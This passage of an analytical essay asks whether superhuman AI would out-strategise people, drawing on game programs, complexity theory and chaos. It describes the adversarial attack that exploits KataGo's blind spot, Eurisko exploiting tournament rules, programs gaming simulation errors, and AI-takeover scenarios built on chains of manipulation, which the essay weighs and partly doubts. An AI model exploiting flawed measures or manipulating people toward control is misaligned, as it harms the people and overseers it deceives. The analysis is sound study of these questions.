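Poker programs made bets that everybody knew were legal but few people could use well. Scharre reports that Libratus, a two-player poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, sometimes bet 20 times the pot and divided its bets among as many as five sizes. Varying the size can give away the strength of a hand. To avoid this, a player needs a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random among options with fixed probabilities, and those probabilities must be right for every bet size.

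Suppose that, in a simplified last round, the bettor holds either an unbeatable hand or nothing, and the opponent can beat only a bluff. If the pot is *P* and the bet is *b*, calling and folding are equally good for the opponent when the share of bets that are bluffs is *b*/(*P* + 2*b*). That share is one in three for a bet equal to the pot, and almost one in two for a bet 20 times as large. A player who uses five bet sizes has to maintain the right share for each one across every hand they could hold.

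Pluribus extended this success to six-player poker, where a program can't rely on the mathematical guarantees available with two players. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm report that Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won an average of 4.8 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. One professional said it made plays humans never make, especially in its bet sizes.

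Pluribus often opened a round of betting after merely calling in the previous round, a move players mock as a "donk bet". Its play supported the professional view that it is usually a mistake to enter a hand by just matching the big blind. Professionals now study with commercial programs that calculate mixed strategies, and very large bets have become common. The new discovery was when those bets were profitable, and people could learn much of that.

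Fighter pilots would find it harder to learn from the program that won AlphaDogfight with head-on gunshots. Scharre quotes a pilot who called such shots "almost impossible" for humans. The simulator also gave the program the other aircraft's exact position, which a real fighter would have to estimate from imperfect sensors.

### Better control of the same armies

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are more like war than chess is, because players command units in real time and can't see everything the enemy is doing. In both games, programs had the same units and resources as their opponents, so Scharre attributes the programs' victories to better command and control.

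OpenAI Five, a team of five Dota agents, beat the reigning world champions in 2019. It coordinated attacks so that each enemy received just enough damage at the right moment, even with a 200-millisecond delay to imitate human reactions. It also moved its characters around the map more often than human teams. Human players already knew about joint attacks and changes of position, but they couldn't match its timing by deciding to copy it.

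DeepMind's AlphaStar showed some originality in StarCraft. The professional Dario Wünsch said it had demonstrated strategies he hadn't thought of. It also built more workers early on than professionals considered efficient, which a human could copy without superhuman reflexes. The first version could see all the visible parts of the map at once and make extremely fast bursts of precise commands in battle, and much of its advantage probably came from these abilities. DeepMind later restricted its view and its rate of action. The restricted version ranked above 99.8% of active players, but this was well short of the lead that chess and Go programs have over world champions.

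Scharre suggests that skilful control of small units may even have kept OpenAI Five and AlphaStar from learning better strategy. Training rewards whatever wins, and this skill is easier to discover than a long plan, so both programs relied on it and may have planned ahead less. They could also be inflexible. When an audience chose a poor set of characters for OpenAI Five, the program kept using familiar tactics that didn't suit them. In a live game against AlphaStar, the professional Grzegorz Komincz repeatedly threatened its base from the air. AlphaStar kept pulling its army back to respond, which gave him time to build a winning force.

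### A superhuman program's blind spot

Go programs seemed much more secure than this until Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. They report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that the opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although the opponent did not play Go well in general.

The attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but new attackers could still beat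 it.

Surrounding a group is the most basic idea in Go, but before the attack no expert had known that KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, would misjudge surrounded groups of a particular shape. A weaker player can therefore beat a superhuman one with a new method if it searches for the stronger side's mistakes. Finding this mistake took a great many games against a copy of KataGo, and an army usually can't practice that much against the enemy's commander.

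### Chess with pieces missing

Odds games, in which the stronger player starts without some of its pieces, show how large a material disadvantage skill can overcome. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods. The Spectator Australia describes a version tuned to start without a knight, and the project has versions for other handicaps. Conventionally, a pawn is worth one point, a knight three, a rook five and a queen nine.

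Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a knight-odds match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and its *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results of another grandmaster, Awonder Liang. The rook-odds games in its *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) include fast games against the world's top 50 grandmasters and slow ones against much weaker tournament players. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes how Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost to Leela at both handicaps.

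| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 |
| Knight | Liang | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 6, 4, 0 |
| Knight | Liang | Longer | 0, 3, 1 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 7, 5, 2 |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 |
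| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |

In very fast games, skill can make up for an even larger disadvantage in material. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to win a 30-game match in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight, a difference of six points of material. When participants in the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* discussed the match, the best result so far was an international master's score of 8 out of 30. One participant objected that games at this speed prove little because people overlook simple threats.

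The slow games support this objection. Leela Chess Zero estimates that Leela, starting a rook down, performed at a rating of 2909 in fast games and 2321 in slow ones. That drop of about 600 points is somewhat larger than the 500 or so that people usually gain from the extra time. At the slow-game rating, a grandmaster rated 2500 with an extra rook would be expected to score about 74% against Leela. These are rough estimates from 31 slow games, but they suggest that a large advantage in skill does not make up for a missing rook once a strong opponent has time to think.

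Leela's way of winning from behind is also familiar. When it starts a rook down, it would lose to perfect play, so it has to keep the position difficult and wait for mistakes. Chess players call this swindling and have long done it. Schut and colleagues note that humans often choose complicated positions to induce mistakes, while AlphaZero learned to look for the best move against an opponent as good as itself. The odds versions of Leela needed special training to win from such bad positions. Their success is strong evidence for better execution of a known strategy, particularly against opponents short of time.

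### What does not carry over from games

Game programs usually depend on fixed rules. Whenever Dota's developers released an update, OpenAI's engineers had to perform what they called "surgery" on the model or retrain it from scratch. In war, one side can introduce a new weapon or break a treaty without warning. Eurisko coped with new rules in 1982, but its designer had a copy of them before the first battle.

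Programs can also practise a game millions of times. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself while learning chess. But the Correlates of War project, a standard source of data on conflict, counts only 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and no two were alike. Simulations could provide more practice, but their designers have to decide what causes an army to break or an ally to leave. A program might learn to exploit an error in the simulation, much as Eurisko exploited tournament rules that did not penalise slow ships. Playing against itself would also teach a program little about how people respond to an offer, and Scharre notes that programs for the negotiation game Diplomacy need human data for this reason.

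A game has a clear score. AlphaGo could trade a large lead for a more certain one because a win by half a point counts as much as any other. Governments often disagree about what would count as winning a war, and they change their minds while fighting it. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and their forces became good at producing high counts while losing the war. A more capable planner given the same measure could have made the problem worse.

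Players in a game also can't change the conditions they play under. Leela can't get an extra rook from outside the game, but a state that lacks ships can find an ally who has them. The real world therefore leaves more room for new methods than any game does, and a clever actor could use them to overcome a material disadvantage that would be decisive in chess. Opponents can change the conditions too. Lenat's opponents could not beat his fleets under the existing rules, but the organisers rewrote those rules and then threatened to close the tournament.

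## What computational complexity rules out and what it leaves open

The best chess programs beat every human player, but they don't play perfectly. Perfect play would require knowing how every position ends when both sides make their best moves, and chess has more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, far too many for any computer to check. Some writers draw on computational complexity theory, the study of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger, to argue that limits of this kind will keep even a superintelligent strategist close to the level of good human ones.

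### How the work grows

Alphabetising a list of names is easy even when the list is long, because twice as many names take only slightly more than twice the work. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is much harder. Ten cities allow 181,440 trips, and 20 allow about 60 million billion. Cleverer methods avoid checking every trip, but even the best known method that guarantees an exact answer takes roughly twice the work for each added city.

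The rate of growth determines how much a faster computer helps:

| Work needed for a problem of size *n* | Largest problem solvable with 1,000 times more computation |
|---|---|
| *n* | 1,000 times as large |
| *n*² | About 32 times as large |
| *n*³ | 10 times as large |
| 2ⁿ | 10 units larger, whatever the size before |

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. An essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, gives three examples that no known method solves this quickly in every case: finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold, and deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula. When phrased as yes-or-no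 questions ("is there a trip shorter than 5,000 kilometres?"), all three are NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, and a fast method for solving one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Almost all experts believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

### The results closest to strategy

A chessboard has a fixed size, so theorists study how the game's difficulty grows by imagining chess on larger boards with more pieces. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the work of deciding who wins this generalised chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under the Japanese rule on repeated positions. These results prove that no tractable method exists, which is only believed to be true for NP-complete problems. However, they concern the hardest positions on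 ever larger boards, and the chess proof drops the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Robson also proved that generalised draughts is just as hard, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues solved the ordinary eight-by-eight game, showing that perfect play leads to a draw.

In most real contests, players' interests are also not completely opposed, as they are in chess. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. When two players have completely opposed interests, a standard method called linear programming finds an equilibrium with a manageable amount of computation, which helps explain the success of two-player poker programs. When their interests partly overlap, as in trade or arms control, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it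 is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but the known general methods may take an enormous number of steps to find it. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved this result for games with more than two players in 2005 and 2006, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended it to two-player games.

The PPAD result assumes that the players want a very precise equilibrium and already have a complete table of payoffs, which no government has. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are intractable. Finding the best reply to a known strategy is also far easier than finding an equilibrium, since a planner only has to work out the average payoff of each option and choose the highest. The difficulty of computing an equilibrium therefore doesn't protect a side whose habits the enemy has learned.

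Hidden information makes planning harder even without an intelligent opponent. Suppose a commander chooses between two actions each morning and receives one of two possible reports each evening. A complete plan has to specify an action for every possible series of reports. A five-day plan contains 31 choices, and there are about 2.1 billion possible plans. A ten-day plan contains 1,023 choices, and the number of possible plans has 308 digits.

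Theorists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan over a limited period is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon later showed that if the period has no limit, no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. The problem is tractable when the commander can see everything relevant, and many POMDPs with a simple structure have good approximate solutions.

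Two commanders who share a goal but can't talk to each other face a harder problem than a single planner. Each sees different reports, and neither can judge a plan without knowing what the other will do in every situation. In the five-day example, they have about 4.6 billion billion pairs of plans to choose from. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that planning for such a team is NEXP-complete, which means no algorithm can solve every case efficiently, whether or not P equals NP. If the commanders can share everything instantly and without penalty, their problem is the same as that of a single planner with more sources of information.

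The last result matters for Bostrom's collective superintelligence because an AI made of many copies would face the team problem whenever an enemy jammed its communications. Identical copies would have an advantage over human units because each would know how the others reason, but it still wouldn't know what the others had seen.

### What a thousandfold advantage buys in chess

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. Looking *d* moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, therefore means examining about 35ᵈ sequences. A computer *k* times faster can look log *k* / log 35 moves further, so a thousandfold increase in speed adds only about 1.9 moves.

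Chess programs get more than this from alpha-beta pruning. When a program finds a reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. If the program examines the best moves first, this reduces the effective number of choices from 35 to its square root, about six. The same thousandfold increase then adds about 3.9 moves.

Searching four moves deeper can be enough to decide nearly every chess game. Chess programmers' traditional rule of thumb is that doubling a program's computation adds about 50 to 70 rating points. The thousandfold increase needed for those four moves is about ten doublings, or 500 to 700 points, and a player with that advantage should score between 95% and 98%. This estimate is probably too high for today's best programs, because each doubling adds less as play improves and draws become more common.

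Andy Jones found a similar pattern when he trained AlphaZero-style programs to play the board game Hex for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Until a program approached perfect play, it won about two-thirds of its games against an opponent with half as much computation. With a fixed amount of computation, programs played worse on larger boards, as complexity theory would suggest, but so did opponents with the same amount.

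Better judgement can also replace a lot of searching, as it did when AlphaZero beat Stockfish. Anyone estimating what AI could achieve from search depth alone would have missed this.

### The argument for a ceiling

Gwern quotes two writers who see complexity as a barrier to superintelligence. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can work on them will always have work. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued against the idea that an AI could rapidly redesign itself to become vastly more intelligent. He pointed to computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s.

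Naam also gave an example in which the work of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as those makers, which would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

Gwern reconstructs the reasoning behind such arguments as a chain of premises:

- Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are computationally hard.
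- Agents can solve hard tasks only when the tasks are small.
- The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than other agents can.
- Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
- Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises are true, AI systems will change little, either individually or together. Gwern accepts the logic but finds each premise questionable or false. He also notes that chess and Go, Myhrvold's examples of what AI had mastered, are hard in the same sense that was supposed to keep AI from mastering mathematics. The 2026 proofs of long-standing conjectures have since made Myhrvold's claim look even weaker.

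**Typical cases.** Complexity proofs usually concern a problem's worst cases, and the cases people meet in practice are often much easier. Gwern reports that researchers have found the exact shortest trip through 85,900 cities. He also quotes work by Jussi Rintanen, whose program found a plan for a satellite problem with 989,250 possible actions by translating it into a logical formula with about 70 million clauses. In an article from the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Bart Selman says that the best reasoning programs can now combine millions of facts, up from 200 or 300 about 25 years earlier. Faster hardware accounts for some of that progress and better algorithms for the rest.

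An opponent can weaken this reply by creating difficult cases on purpose. Gwern mentions that an attacker who controls the data given to Quicksort, a sorting method, can force it to run at its slowest. The researchers who beat KataGo similarly searched for the kind of position it misjudged. Cryptographers go further and choose problems that are hard in nearly every case. A general can't plan only for typical cases, as a delivery company can, and has to expect the enemy to look for the worst ones. But if the enemy scatters its forces widely enough to make them hard for a computer to analyze, they also become harder to command.

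**Approximation.** Accepting an imperfect answer can save a huge amount of work. By 2007 researchers had found a trip through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Gwern notes that the same applies to Naam's own example of chemistry, where chemists use approximations because exact physics would take far too long. But if the costs of travel between cities can be any numbers at all, as with some air fares, no tractable method can guarantee a trip within even a thousand times the lowest cost, unless NP-complete problems are tractable after all, contrary to common belief.

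Complexity theory describes how quickly the computation a problem requires grows with the problem's size, and by design it leaves out how fast a particular machine runs. Two strategists can face the same rate of growth while one works thousands of times faster, and Gwern thinks that being able to solve a problem two or ten times as large is more than a slight advantage. He also objects that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation. An AI could obtain more, and it could always make an equally intelligent copy of itself, so Naam's figure of 70% can't be taken literally.

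How much extra computation helps depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a millionfold increase in computation allows a problem 1,000 times as large. If the work doubles with each added unit, the same increase allows only 20 more units, and a rival with far fewer resources could achieve most of that gain. Gwern's reply therefore works well against Naam's *n*² example but less well for problems where the work grows exponentially even in typical cases.

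**Changing the problem.** A planner can sometimes replace a hard problem with an easier one that serves the same purpose. Gwern's examples include warehouse owners who put barcodes on the floor so that robots don't have to recognise their surroundings. He also describes how, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency got around encryption by intercepting computers in the post to add hardware bugs, tapping cables, stealing or subpoenaing secret keys, and weakening software standards. The agency rarely needed to solve the mathematical problems that encryption relies on.

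This reply is the most relevant to whether greater intelligence produces new methods. The convoys of 1917 also changed the problem, since escorts no longer had to search the whole ocean for submarines. That substitution was already known, but an agent that understood its goals better might find others that nobody had considered. Complexity theory can't rule this out, because its proofs apply only to the problem as stated.

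A small advantage can matter enormously in a competition. Gwern gives the example of a shipping company that removes the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes, which could give it a major advantage over its rivals if its profit margin is only a few per cent. He also notes that people have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. Animals seem to gain less from each extra neuron as brains get larger, but the consequences for the planet have still been vast. Barak and Edelman would credit much of that impact to language and accumulated knowledge, which the neuron count doesn't measure.

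Repeated contests make small edges larger. Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at about 2882, and Gwern takes 3358 as the 2016 rating of Komodo, then one of the strongest programs. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

If Komodo won each game with that probability, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches and lose about one in 500.

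This calculation treats every game as a win or a loss. An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so 0.94 could also mean 88 wins and 12 draws in every 100 games. Carlsen would then never win a game, and Komodo would fail to win a match only when all five games were drawn, about once in 40,000 matches. Draws therefore don't weaken Gwern's point. A more serious problem is that programs and people mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions, so the 476-point gap is only approximate.

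An edge also takes many contests to add up. A player with a 60% chance of winning each game wins about 68% of five-game matches and about 98% of 101-game matches. A trading firm may compete thousands of times a day, while a government may face one nuclear crisis in a generation.

### Geist on the fog of war

Military planners have long hoped that computers would let commanders see everything on a battlefield. A review in Insight Turkey traces this hope from SAGE, a computerised American air-defence network of the 1950s, to the Gulf War of 1991. In 1996 the chief of staff of the US Air Force predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. If a state could find and target an enemy's missile launchers and submarines in this way, it could hope to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they could retaliate.

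Edward Geist, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that no computer can reliably provide this view. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, distinguishes two reasons. The first is that the information may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false reports. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory about their reliability, and any data used to build that theory may be unreliable too. In an interview transcribed in KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters...* (2023), Geist said that a bigger computer can't make up for knowledge its owner doesn't have.

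Geist's other reason is computational complexity. Many different situations could produce the same set of reports. If each of 20 suspected missile launchers may be real or a decoy, there are about a million possible combinations. With 40 launchers, there are about a trillion. More reports can eliminate some combinations, but the computer also has to check each new report against all the others. Lin explains that the computation needed can grow faster than anyone can add computers.

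This difficulty arises only when the reports depend on one another. If each suspected launcher were independent of the others, a computer could examine them one at a time, and 40 would take twice as long as 20. But one commander may have placed all the decoys according to a single plan, so learning whether one suspected launcher is a decoy changes the odds for the rest. Computer scientists represent such connections with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which facts affect the probability of which others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even guaranteeing a good approximation is NP-hard in general. But exact answers are easy to compute when the connections are few and simple.

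Lin thinks highly of Geist's argument but adds that a commander might never meet the worst case, and that a nearly correct picture might be good enough. These qualifications match Gwern's points about typical cases and approximation. Both qualifications depend on whether the system's designers understand the battlefield well enough to make sound assumptions. An enemy will try to make those assumptions false, and Geist expects AI to be especially useful for hiding and deceiving.

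How accurate a picture of the enemy's forces has to be depends on its purpose. In a conventional battle, an army that finds 95% of the enemy's tanks has a large advantage. A disarming strike against nuclear forces has to be almost perfect, because one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Suppose an enemy has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 100 is only about 37%. Geist's argument is therefore strongest for disarming strikes, his subject, and applies much less to ordinary campaigns, where a better approximation is often enough to win.

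Geist has since turned to the limits of AI more generally. RAND's list of his publications includes a 2025 report, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, described in its subtitle as a preliminary framework for identifying fundamental limits on artificial general intelligence.

### How much room there is above human strategists

Computationally hard problems limit every strategist, but they don't show how close people already are to the limit. Pebblebed's essay describes intractable problems as walls that could box in even a superintelligence. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or humans can do, since online banking relies on calculations that attackers can't complete. But intractable problems constrain human strategists too, and an AI that can't plan a perfect campaign could still plan a far better one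 than its opponent.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist quoted by Gwern, says that robots trying to defeat humanity would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" through evolution, not an efficient way to solve every NP problem. A speaker in Edge's *HUMANS* observes that no realistic agent can always take the best action regardless of how hard it is to compute. A commenter on the online essay *superintelligence is not omniscience* believes that superintelligence will have limits and that there is plenty of room for intelligence above the human level, but objects that the essay treats these as one claim.

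For a few problems, we know the limit on further improvement. The 2007 route around the world was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, so no intelligence could shorten it by more than that while still visiting every place. A larger saving would require changing the task, for example by finding that many of the visits were unnecessary. That would be a new method if planners had never considered it.

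No one has calculated a similar bound for a war, a trade policy or an alliance. Complexity results can't supply one, because they start from a fixed description of the options and measure how much work it takes to choose well among them. They are therefore mainly about execution. They also give some reason to expect undiscovered methods in difficult fields, where the best known plans are only the best that people have found so far.

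## How far ahead any strategist can predict

Even a planner with unlimited computing power would lack some of the information needed to predict the future. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew the position of everything in the universe and every force acting on it. Nobody can measure the world that precisely, and in many systems small measurement errors soon lead to large errors in prediction.

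### The horizon formula

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, errors grow exponentially, so two starting points that look identical can lead to completely different results. Scientists call this sensitivity to initial conditions. If the error at the start is δ, the error after a time *t* is about δe^(λ*t*). Setting this equal to the largest error the forecaster can accept, and solving for the time, gives

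T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

- T is how far ahead the forecast stays acceptable.
- δ is the error in measuring the starting conditions.
- Δ is the largest acceptable error.
- λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If Δ is the typical error of a simple rule of thumb, such as assuming average weather for the time of year, then T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than that rule.

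Suppose errors double every two days, so their growth rate λ is about 0.35 per day. Measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by (ln 1,000)/λ, or about 20 days, and each further 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement. *Lecture notes #9 Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kartofelev, 2024) gives an example in which a millionfold improvement makes the forecast last only 2.5 times as long.

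Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out in *Predictability* that the prediction horizon T depends mostly on λ, the rate at which errors grow, which a forecaster can't change by measuring better. The formula also assumes that all errors are very small and grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, which makes the limit stricter.

The physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why more detailed weather models might never forecast beyond a fixed limit. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air in each box as uniform. Suppose a model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes might add 3.5 days, and halving it again only 1.75, because errors in smaller boxes grow faster. Ten halvings would make the boxes about a thousand times narrower but extend the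 forecast only to 13.99 days, and no number of halvings would extend it past 14. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion impose such a limit, but simulations suggest they do. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe tiny disturbances that spread to the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

AI weather models now forecast about as well as physics-based models, but they can make the weather look more predictable than it is. Palmer describes an earlier test in which Selz and Craig cut the starting error to a thousandth of its usual size. The smallest errors then grew very quickly in the physics-based models, as theory predicts, but the AI model did not reproduce this growth.

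Machine learning does better on simpler chaotic systems. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 such systems, and the best predictions lasted up to two dozen Lyapunov times. An error grows about 2.7 times in one Lyapunov time, and about 26 billion times in 24 of them. Those methods learned from clean, computer-generated data, whereas an intelligence service that isn't sure how many tanks are in a forest starts with a far larger error.

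### Barak and Edelman on longer plans

No one has measured λ for a war or a market. Barak and Edelman say that companies and countries need not be chaotic in the strict mathematical sense to be hard to predict. It is enough that small differences have large effects and that a plan's success depends on many people who are themselves hard to predict.

They argue that better information processing gives less of an advantage as plans reach further ahead. Over a short period, a sophisticated forecast can be much more accurate than a simple one. Both get worse over longer periods, until neither is better than a rule of thumb. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or hopeless and concentrate on those in between, where effort improves the forecast.

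Barak and Edelman separate two kinds of work. People can judge a bridge design, a computer program or a scientific paper when it is finished, but they can't judge a ten-year strategy for a company or a country with any confidence until they have carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at the first kind, and people will be able to use those systems too. An AI with long-term goals would therefore compete against humans who have their own AI systems for engineering, analysis and security.

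A thought experiment compares two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI advisers, and another run entirely by AI. In the first firm, the advisers simulate the effects of a decision and explain them in terms that people can check. For example, they might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the second, the AI chief executive chooses a strategy that has no short explanation and whose individual steps don't improve any measurable goal. It resembles a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to a player who has worked through an enormous number of possible replies. The board would have to trust the AI blindly for years.

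Barak and Edelman think that unpredictable events would make elaborate plans much less useful than they are in chess, and so an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage. They admit that an AI might have superhuman intuition it can't explain, but see no evidence for this in the successes of deep learning.

Long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 36% of 20-step attempts reach the end, but only 0.6% of 100-step attempts do. A company also can't go back to an earlier decision and try something else, as AlphaZero could with chess positions.

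A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs only one brilliant long-term plan, so they would have to show that no such plan exists. They don't need to show this, because the AI would also have to know beforehand which of its plans was the brilliant one. Another commenter notes that scientists follow long-term programmes too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman made it work. This objection is stronger because it suggests that intelligence can help with distant goals when the facts involved stay the same.

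### Testing the Swedish evidence

Barak and Edelman support their argument with the average scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive test, which they take from research by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges; political scientists | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
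| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors; chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |

The heads of the largest companies earned about three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman say that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

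The figures don't measure how much intelligence helps someone once they have the job. Medical schools select heavily on academic ability, while boards and voters also look for other qualities. Suppose that medical schools chose only on test scores, that boards gave equal weight to test scores and an unrelated trait such as charm, and that both were equally choosy. Chief executives would then score about 71% (1/√2) as far above average as doctors, or 0.85 standard deviations above it, which matches the real figure for large companies. The assumptions are invented and the exact match is luck, but the example shows that differences in selection could produce the gap without any difference in how far ahead people plan.

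Barak and Edelman reply that companies already spend so much on chief executives that they would hire cleverer ones if it paid. But companies can hire only people who exist, and few are outstanding at everything. A company that used an AI system wouldn't have to give up charm to get intelligence, because a person could still give its speeches.

The figures for chief executives alone support the opposite conclusion. Barak and Edelman count a job as long-term partly because it involves many people, yet scores rise with the size of the company. Larger companies may have a better choice of candidates, but that is also an effect of selection. The gap between doctors and the heads of large companies is only about a third of a standard deviation, too small to show what would happen with a mind far outside the human range.

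AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives a fairer reading of the evidence than Barak and Edelman, whose argument it accepts only in part. It agrees that chaos reduces the benefit of each extra unit of intelligence, but finding the best rules of thumb and using them well can still be difficult, so greater intelligence may still help. It concludes that an AI's lead over people with AI tools may be smaller than many expect, but that Barak and Edelman haven't shown it to be close to zero.

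### Avoiding and controlling what nobody can predict

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that there is a limit to how well any intelligence can predict. Humans may already be close to the best possible performance at a task because it is very easy, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. Predicting a chaotic system far ahead is hard in this second way, because no amount of intelligence can recover information that the chaos has erased.

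A planner may still know the averages. A supply officer can't predict which trucks will break down next month but may know that about five in a hundred will. Heninger and Johnson add that averages can also change unpredictably, or settle into one of several patterns depending on how things began. For example, the officer's figure might be useless once the trucks leave paved roads.

Even a near-perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original's activity within about a second wherever that activity is chaotic. People still have habits that others can predict, but a plan that depends on exactly what a dozen strangers will say next week won't work. This limit counts most clearly against stories in which an AI says something to one person, who then speaks slightly differently to another, and a long chain of such events ends with the AI in control of the world. AI Impacts calls the argument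 behind such stories ridiculous.

One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay replies that a capable planner wouldn't choose a plan that relies on predicting unpredictable things. People can't predict the weather a month ahead, so they build roofs. The commenter argues that intelligence is about making certain results more likely, which often doesn't require a precise forecast. Another commenter says that a well-designed AI would look for plans that don't rely on such predictions.

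AI Impacts illustrates chaos with pinball, where nobody can predict a ball's path after more than a few bounces. Skilled players keep the ball where they can control it. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* therefore objects that being unable to predict an unattended ball doesn't prove there is a limit to how well someone can play. The objection is right about pinball, but some strategists can't avoid chaotic situations, as when a government has to deal with a collapsing ally.

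A more ambitious answer is to control what can't be predicted. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a talk around 1950 in which the mathematician John von Neumann described his hopes for using computers in meteorology. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* gives Dyson's recollection, which is not a direct quotation of von Neumann: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." The idea is that if a small disturbance can change the weather, a well-chosen one could change it in a desired direction.

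More than 75 years later, people can seed clouds but can't steer storms. AI Impacts explains that a controller would have to act on the same things that the chaos amplifies, and do so faster than the Lyapunov time. Suppose again that errors double every two days. A controller who corrects the system once a day has to undo errors that have grown by a factor of about 1.4, while one who corrects it once a week faces errors that have grown by a factor of about 11. A controller who loses contact with the system will soon be unable to control it.

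### How well people and AI forecast politics

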